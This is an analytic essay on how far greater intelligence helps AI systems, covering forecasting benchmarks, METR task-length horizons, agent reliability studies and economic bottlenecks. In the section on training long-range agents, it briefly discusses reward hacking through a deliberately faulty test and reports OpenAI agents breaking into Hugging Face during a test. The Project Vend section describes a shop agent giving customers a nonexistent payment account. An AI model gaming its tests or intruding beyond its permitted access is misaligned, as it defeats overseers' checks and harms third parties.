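In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor say there are relatively few real-world tasks at which AI can "blow past human performance", as it has at chess. At many other tasks, they think, people are already close to the irreducible error, which no reasoner could remove. Their two examples are forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests.

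The scoring rule that most forecasting competitions use, the Brier score, shows what irreducible error means. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose that, on all the information available, the right probability for an event is $p$, and a forecaster says $q$. The expected score is

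$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

Better reasoning can remove only the second term. If the right probability is 0.6 and the forecaster says 0.7, the expected score is 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25, so perfect reasoning would remove 4% of the error. But the right probability, $p$, depends on what information the forecaster has. If a new poll moved it to 0.9, the first term would fall to 0.09. A system that can find and read ten thousand more documents may therefore avoid some error that looks irreducible to a person with an hour to spend.

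An older formal argument reaches a similar conclusion about data. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, modelled prediction with Bayes' rule,

$$P(H|D) = \frac{P(D|H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

where $P(H)$ is the probability the agent gives to a hypothesis before seeing the data $D$, and $P(H|D)$ is the probability it should give afterwards. The agent could improve in four ways: by calculating more accurately, by calculating faster, by starting with better prior probabilities, or by getting better data. Accuracy has a ceiling, because nothing can apply the rule better than perfectly. The hardware limits speed. The agent cannot intelligently choose better priors without using data, since priors are by definition what it believed before the data came in. That leaves data, which the agent has to get from the world outside.

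Suppose two explanations are equally likely, and each observation has a 60% chance of pointing to the correct one. A perfect reasoner with one observation picks the right explanation 60% of the time, and more thought cannot raise that. With ten independent observations it is right about 73% of the time, and with a hundred about 98%.

Benthall was arguing against the idea that an AI system could quickly become far better at prediction just by rewriting its own code, and the argument is fairly strong against that idea. It is weaker as a limit on AI in general, because Benthall puts no bound on how much data can help, and a company can give its system more data and faster computers. Benthall's model also doesn't show how far people are from applying Bayes' rule perfectly, and they may be a long way off. A system can get some kinds of data much faster than others. It can read public records in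 seconds, but it would have to wait years for the results of a clinical trial.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests of reasoning, defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*. In a later post, which Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". On this view, making a system more intelligent is like making a ball rounder, and once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further polishing hardly matters. Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height but thinks Chollet is mostly wrong.

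Chollet is surely right that there is a bound, since nobody can learn more from evidence than it supports. But the comparison with a ball doesn't show how close human intelligence already is to that bound. A limit on the conversion ratio also doesn't limit how much a system can learn in total. Two systems that learn equally well from each page will end up with very different knowledge if one reads a million times as many pages.

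Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, an essay from July 2026, notes that AI has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, while daily life remains much the same. Some writers conclude that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. Others, such as Ruxandra Teslo, blame governance and other frictions. Either explanation would account for the slow pace of visible change, so we can't tell from that pace which is correct or count it as support for Chollet.

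The AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should fall at the human level. It argues that exceptional people and people with better methods keep overtaking whoever last seemed to have reached the limit. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed to be at the limit. In 2010, individual "superforecasters" would have, the few people whom Tetlock found to be consistently more accurate than everyone else. By 2020, the best forecasters were teams of superforecasters. The project concedes that forecasting may have less room for improvement than most skills.

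A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, supports the group's point. Superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Such a fivefold increase in range is rarely possible in a chaotic system. In pinball, extending a forecast from two bounces to ten would require measuring the ball's starting conditions about 390,000 times more precisely. So ordinary forecasters were probably limited mainly by their methods. But the study does not show how much better than superforecasters a forecaster could be.

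*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* extends the argument to other skills. Its examples include Trevor Rainbolt, who can identify a country from a photograph shown for a tenth of a second, and the FBI negotiator Chris Voss, who, over the telephone, persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender. Commenters objected that years of practice at one narrow task explain such feats better than general intelligence, and that surrounded robbers often have good reason to surrender anyway. These objections weaken the link to intelligence, but Rainbolt's skill still shows that typical performance can be far below what is possible, even at a task most people would think hopeless. According to one commenter, AI systems trained for that task have been much better than Rainbolt for years.

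### AI forecasters against trained people

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. AI was still behind at the time. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test, while superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models and projected that the models would pass them by mid-2027.

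The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, combines several language models that break a question into parts, search for recent information and pool their forecasts. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate statistically to compare them with today's systems. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

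ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Some are about series of numbers, such as share prices, and AI systems have an advantage there because they can look up a great deal of data. The others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these market questions too, which the institute considered significant because they often require judgement about one-off events. But the test gives forecasters the market price, as Dominus (2026) points out in *The copier line*. Of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, 442 did worse on market questions than the price they had received, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. Equal scores on these questions may therefore partly reflect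 equal willingness to trust the market.

The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, gives more direct evidence. In spring 2026 people took the first two places, and an AI system from the start-up Preseen came third. In July, Metaculus users put the chance of an AI system winning the summer cup at 15%, as Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. An AI system won on 5 September, and others took second and fifth place. The Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it, and that it beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

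The cup is a weak test of who forecasts best. It has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, its entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions look only a few months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares recent cup results to exhibition matches. He still thinks AI systems are now close to human performance, mainly because they can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's electoral board. He thinks people often rely on judgement because they don't have time for the full analysis, which is rarely a problem for AI systems.

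These results don't yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI would not get meaningfully ahead of people. AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters within about a year, and may have slightly passed them. But the prediction will remain true only if AI stops improving almost immediately. It is also getting harder to test, because many human forecasters now use AI for their research.

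To choose an action, a planner has to predict what would happen if it took that action, but most questions in these contests ask only whether something will happen. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The researchers he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. For example, a bad economy might help the opposition win an election and also continue after it, so an opposition victory would predict a bad economy without causing one. To study this problem, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it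 makes.

AI systems and superforecasters have both repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Alexander says they gave only a 5% chance that in 2026 AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Nobody has had time to test AI forecasts over decades. A forecaster at Mantic, another start-up, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement is still better for forecasts years ahead.

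### How large the lead could become

In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves, who writes the AGI Friday newsletter, expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting. He bases this on a study he co-wrote in 2010, when prediction markets were supposed to transform decision-making. The study compared markets with very simple statistical models of American sports and film revenues. The markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than the models' for sports and 6% smaller for films. Reeves concludes that most things people want to predict are like next month's weather, and that a few obvious facts contain nearly all the usable information.

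In his reply, Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander puts the chance that AI will get far beyond the best people at about 70%. He points out that learning which two teams are playing and how good they are reduces the error in sports forecasts by only 0.8 percentage points, and that switching to a prediction market removes another 0.4, half as much. Leagues also try to make results unpredictable by using salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated this objection and checked games between strong and weak teams separately, where they found that the markets' advantage was still small.

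Alexander's other evidence comes from geopolitics. In the sports data, markets beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.04 Brier points, while professional forecasters on Metaculus beat it by 0.13 on geopolitical questions. The larger gain shows that geopolitics is more predictable than sport, though partly because it includes easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. The 0.13 also measures error that people have already removed, but Reeves and Alexander disagree about how much of the remaining error anyone could remove.

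To estimate this, Alexander uses three analogies and a scale on which professional forecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight would score 100. If the best possible AI improved on top forecasters as much as markets improved on simple models in Reeves's study, it would score 56. If it improved on Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting team, as much as Samotsvety improved on ordinary superforecasters, it would score 65. If people were as far from perfect forecasting as chess champions are from perfect chess, it would score 85. When a market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, he estimates that the three hypothetical systems would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%.

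Alexander admits that much of this is rough arithmetic, and none of the analogies measures how unpredictable world events are. But judging by the numbers, the two writers disagree less than they seem to. Alexander finds a gain of four percentage points exciting, and Reeves could call the same gain "slightly superhuman".

Alexander and Reeves disagree more sharply about what a plateau would mean. Alexander called forecasting a great test case for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because if AI levelled off near the best human forecasters, it might do the same at other skills. Reeves thinks forecasting is an exception and expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most other things. He compares it to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, so we would learn nothing about a machine from its failure to beat people at it. Reeves seems right that a low ceiling in forecasting would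 not imply a low ceiling elsewhere, since some skilled work doesn't depend on predicting events like elections. An engineer, for example, can test a bridge design against known loads.

### What a small edge is worth

Whether a few percentage points matter depends on how often the forecaster can use them. Suppose a bettor wins 55% of bets that pay even odds, and each time stakes a fraction $f$ of current wealth. If $p$ is the chance of winning, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by

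$$g = p \ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

per bet. The best stake, known as the Kelly fraction, is $f = 2p - 1$, which here is 10% of wealth. Substituting the numbers gives

$$g = 0.55 \ln 1.1 + 0.45 \ln 0.9 \approx 0.005$$

One such bet adds almost nothing. But after 1,000 bets the logarithm of the bettor's money has typically grown by 5, and $e^5$ is about 150, so $1,000 has become about $150,000. About 6% of such bettors would still end up with less than they started with because of bad luck. Doubling the edge, so that the bettor wins 60% of the time, would roughly quadruple the growth rate.

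One of Preseen's founders used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, according to the Hindustan Times. It would typically take about 2,200 bets with a 55% chance of winning to produce the same 55,000-fold gain. Few people could research that many bets in seven months, but Alexander notes that an AI system can bet on hundreds of markets a week. It can also skip any market whose price looks right, which ForecastBench entrants cannot do. The founder's return was far from typical, as it was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch, whose system came fifth in the summer cup, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio.

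Such growth cannot continue for long. After 3,000 bets, the imaginary bettor who began with $1,000 would have over $3 billion and would need someone to take the other side of a bet of more than $300 million at even odds. Large bets also move the price, which reduces the bettor's edge. Alexander asked the man who had made the $2 million whether he could multiply it by as much again. The man said no, because his system had already taken most of the easy money and others with similar systems were competing for the rest.

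Many important decisions can't be repeated a thousand times. A government deciding whether to go to war benefits from a five-point improvement only once, and may never learn whether the forecast was good. A forecaster's edge also depends on how well others forecast. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other founder, says he expects AI systems to dominate the consumer prediction markets soon. If they do, an AI system trading there would have to forecast better than the other AI systems to make money, because its lead over unaided people would earn it very little.

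## Carrying out long tasks without direction

To cut a haulage firm's fuel bill, an AI system would have to get the delivery records, work out which routes waste fuel, draw up better ones and send them to the drivers. If a new route crossed a closed bridge, the system would have to notice and find another. Even a perfect traffic forecast would not save fuel without these steps. Agency therefore takes more than answering questions well, because the agent has to decide what to do next, spot and repair its own mistakes, and stop when the job is finished or hopeless.

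These abilities don't always improve together. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than with the knowledge any single step required. Agents can also have trouble stopping. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as solving extremely hard problems but often misjudging what the user wanted and drifting into work nobody asked for. This is one writer's impression, though he reports that feedback from most users was also negative.

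### How errors compound

If a task has $n$ steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes it capable of tasks ten times as long, even though the improvement looks trivial on a test of single steps. So greater cognitive capability might help a great deal with long tasks even where there is very little room to improve on each step.

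The agent can also get this benefit by correcting its mistakes. If it errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps end in lasting failure, and it completes 100 steps 90% of the time. It could also retry the whole task. An agent with a 37% chance of finishing a task has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, though its chance of succeeding in all five is below 1%. Retrying helps only if someone can tell which attempt worked and the failed attempts did no harm. Software with automatic tests often meets both conditions, while a negotiation with a supplier usually meets neither.

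Real errors are not independent, and an early misunderstanding can spoil all the work that follows. The formula also applies only when later steps depend on earlier ones. METR points out that solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems is not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide the work. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix exposes a new problem.

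### Measuring the length of a task

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group measures it. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. (For some tasks it has only an expert's estimate.) It then connects a model to suitable tools, runs it six times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time:

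$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the value of $t$ at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's 50% horizon as 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails to find its limit, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones available. In May, METR estimated the horizon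 of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the new long tasks are estimates, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

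The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low if the people METR timed were systematically slower or faster than typical professionals. Counting the people who failed would raise horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which might also change the doubling time.

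Making a task ten times longer, measured by how long it takes people, adds more difficulty for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

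### What the 80% horizon adds

METR also reports how long a task can be if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. Comparing the two horizons gives a rough test of whether failures really accumulate at a steady rate. If Mythos Preview had the same chance of failing in every hour of human work, and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, its chance of completing a task of $t$ hours would be $2^{-t/16}$. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives

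$$t = 16 \times \log_2(1/0.8) \approx 5.2 \text{ hours}$$

The measured 80% horizon was about 3 hours, though Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives it as 4 hours. The model therefore failed more often on fairly short tasks than it would have at a constant failure rate.

The most likely reason is that some tasks are harder for a model than others of the same length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model fails some short tasks because they need an ability it lacks. By the same reasoning, it will complete some very long tasks because they need nothing it is bad at. If a model had a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 3-hour one, a curve of the form METR uses would give it about an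 18% chance of completing a 100-hour task. A constant failure rate with the same 50% point would give 1.3%. But for 99% success, the curve would limit the model to tasks that take people about 4 minutes, compared with 14 minutes at a constant failure rate.

These figures are extrapolations, and the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons behind them could be a measurement error. The 16-hour estimate for the 50% horizon is at the edge of what METR's tasks could measure. If the true figure was 9 hours, a constant failure rate would predict an 80% horizon of almost exactly 3 hours, but if it was well above 16 hours, the gap is wider than it looks. An 80% success rate would be too low for a job like running a payroll unsupervised, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

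### From test tasks to ordinary work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that, because of these and other weaknesses, the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: they involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, they rarely require economising on a scarce resource, and few of them penalise mistakes. METR also acknowledges that the people it times, like new employees, know little about the project beforehand, and that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

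Witkin goes too far, because agents have also improved at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on the shorter ones. But success depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

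Naam applies a stricter standard, 80% success, to the same company's data. He finds a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap comes from which people are timed. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert who knows the field may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR times. A tenfold difference, the top of that estimate, could reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. Researchers may also give agents harder assignments as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate.

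Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters' curves predicted. This is compatible with the rapid gains on longer tasks, because agents can become able to do many more difficult jobs while still failing a fair number of easy ones, and a high success rate depends mainly on the easy ones.

### Capability and reliability

A reliable agent succeeds consistently, copes with small changes and avoids failures that nobody can undo. Average success rates do not measure this. In a July 2026 lecture, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan gave the example of an agent with 70% accuracy. It might always succeed at the same 70% of its tasks, so a company could use it for those. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which he called "pretty useless". He reported that over about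 two years accuracy had risen dramatically, but reliability by only five or ten percentage points.

The study behind that claim is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve measures:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, each time it attempts a task.
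- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool breaks, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.
- Safety is how rarely it breaks rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how little harm follows when it does.

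Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps. They also used 26 simulated customer-service requests to an airline from τ-bench, after leaving out 24 that contained errors. They ran every task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, altered data formats and tools that failed a fifth of the time.

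The main text of their paper reports "small improvements", moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, and does not give Narayanan's figure of five to ten points. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a task was reworded without changing its meaning. Recent models were better at judging how often they would be right, though on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. They also broke far fewer rules, but this improvement does not count towards the overall score, which excludes safety so that a good average cannot hide a rare disaster.

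The way Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency makes progress look smaller in another respect. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$, its consistency on that task is

$$(2p - 1)^2$$

The consistency measure is meant to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that always fails scores 1, just like one that always succeeds. Suppose an old model never solves a task and a new one solves it 80% of the time. Consistency falls from 1 to 0.36, although the user is plainly better off. Consistency can also stay flat while the number of tasks that agents nearly always complete grows. Part of the score rewards taking the same steps each time, which an auditor may want but which isn't necessary to achieve a goal. Most models were already close to the maximum for coping with broken tools, so that part of the score could hardly rise.

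Even so, the results suggest that reliability doesn't automatically come with capability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can approach a problem in more ways and so varies more between runs. The results come from only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each. Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling high stakes. Occasional failures matter less when a person checks the work, and Rabanser and colleagues think this is why programmers widely adopted coding assistants despite their errors.

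### Can training produce long-range agents?

In 2022, before any of these agents existed, Barak and Edelman gave a reason to expect AI to remain better at short tasks. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens whatever led to reward. Barak and Edelman consider a system that gets its reward only after $H$ steps. If each step has a probability $d$ of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward is

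$$(1-d)^H$$

Compounding errors also make long tasks hard to learn. With a 10% chance of a dead end at each step, a system gets through 50 steps about once in 194 attempts and through 100 steps about once in 38,000. Nearly all its attempts end without a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, avoided this problem because a game allows few moves at each turn and the program can return to an earlier position and try something else. Someone running a company can't go back three years and try a different strategy.

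Reinforcement learning has since worked much better than that argument might suggest, and Newsroom America credits it with driving the gains in coding and mathematics. The formula was right, but $d$ turned out to be smaller than one might have feared, because developers start with language models that have already learned from human writing how most steps go. If each step has a 1% chance of a dead end, a system gets through 50 steps 60% of the time. Programming tasks also resemble chess because a computer can restore the starting position and check the result. As Barak and Edelman argued, reinforcement learning is still difficult to apply where success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research.

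Barak and Edelman also argue that a system trained on short tasks won't necessarily develop long-term goals. Suppose a program trained to write software that passes tests is later asked to write the tests too. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score on that task, and collect easy rewards on every later one. They don't expect this, because training rewarded the program for each task separately and never for its total over time. GPT-3 behaved as they predict. After ten or so repetitions of "blah", the next word becomes very easy to guess, so a model that maximised its total score might repeat the word endlessly, but GPT-3 did not.

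This is a good argument against assuming that long-term goals must emerge, though Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that training in short episodes could produce them by accident. It is less useful for predicting the limits of what agents will do, because a user can give an agent a long-term goal. Barak and Edelman define a goal as whatever most simply explains an agent's actions in hindsight. By that definition, an agent that competently runs a shop for a year on someone's instructions has a year-long goal, however short its training tasks were. Short-term objectives can also have large effects, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

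### Trials in open settings

Running a shop is a convenient test because mistakes cost money. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the model was good at finding suppliers but lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to pay into an account that did not exist. In a second phase, which Anthropic described that December, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit. One of the most useful changes was making the agent follow fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

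Andon Labs also built a simulation, which allows repeated trials. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the single human player, but it sold nothing in one of its five runs. Every model had runs in which its performance collapsed, typically after it misread a delivery date, and few recovered. In a harder version that lasts a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

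Freelance work is more varied. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including animation, architecture and data analysis. Half had taken the freelancers more than 11 hours. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version, and in October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Newer models may do far better, and many of the projects needed visual skills that have little to do with planning. But the result shows that agents' ability to complete programming tasks that take people a few hours implied little about their ability to do paid work in general.

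Agents have done some open-ended jobs well. In 2026, an agent run by CRUX, a Princeton-led project, built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with very little human help. The agent had to deal with Apple's forms and review process as well as write code, but the job had a clear finish, since Apple either accepts an app or rejects it.

Research has no such end point. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions from two unpublished research papers, so they could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. But METR's November tests had similar results. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations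 useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own work that autumn, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

Another METR trial measured how far agents get as they spend more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The task came from a public contest in which volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% of speed. Each agent could spend up to $10,000, which would buy about 4% at the human rate. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, achieved about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned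 out to be noise. The better agents were cheaper than people up to a certain budget, which was at most $3,300. Above that budget, people made more progress for the money, though METR regards its estimate of the human cost as very uncertain.

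## Physical means and other bottlenecks

Even an agent that never made a mistake could cut the haulage firm's fuel bill only so far, because the goods would still have to travel in lorries that burn diesel. Further cuts would take electric lorries or a depot closer to the customers, which require money, materials and time as well as thought. A bottleneck is an input other than cognition whose scarcity limits the result. People who expect modest results from very capable AI usually have bottlenecks in mind, while those who expect huge results usually think AI could get round them.

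### Cognition as one input among several

Economists often use this formula to describe how two inputs combine:

$$Y = \left[aC^{\rho} + (1-a)P^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $C$ is the amount of cognition, and $P$ is the amount of physical inputs such as machines, energy and materials. The weight $a$, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the work depends on cognition. The exponent $\rho$, which is at most 1, describes how easily one input replaces the other. When $\rho$ is below zero, the inputs are complements, so having a lot of one is of limited use without the other. They are substitutes when $\rho$ is above zero, as when planning a better route saves diesel. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, $1/(1-\rho)$, which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

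Suppose $a = 0.5$ and $P = 1$. At $\rho = -1$, the formula becomes $Y = 2/(1 + 1/C)$, so output stays below 2 however large $C$ gets. At $\rho = 0.5$, it becomes $Y = (0.5\sqrt{C} + 0.5)^2$, so a hundredfold increase in cognition, from $C = 1$ to $C = 100$, raises output from 1 to $(5 + 0.5)^2$, or about 30.

| Cognition | Output at ρ = −1 | Output at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
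| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2,550 |

The weak claim, that more capability raises achievement when resources stay fixed, is true in both columns. But at $\rho = -1$, someone with 100 units of cognition would gain almost nothing from more of it, and could nearly double output by doubling the physical inputs.

The weight $a$ also matters. If it is 0.99, unlimited cognition raises output a hundredfold even at $\rho = -1$. Proving a theorem probably has a similarly high weight on cognition, since it requires little besides a computer. An AI system with a narrow aim may therefore need hardly any of the economy, even if bottlenecks limit the economy as a whole.

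Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point without the algebra in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed asking how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same, which he called the "marginal returns to intelligence". An air force with no planes left, for example, gains little by hiring pilots. In the worked example, the marginal return to cognition starts at 0.5. After cognition grows a hundredfold, the return falls to about 0.0002 at $\rho = -1$, but only to 0.28 at $\rho = 0.5$.

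Amodei's list of possible limits included the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expected intelligent AI systems to find ways around many of these in time. He imagined millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate, and guessed that they could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, roughly ten times the normal pace.

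### Estimates of ρ

Nobody has measured $\rho$ for thinking and physical inputs in general. The largest relevant study is about software, where the scarce input is people's time. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. These are their estimates for developers who had adopted every kind of tool, up to agents that work unattended:

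| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

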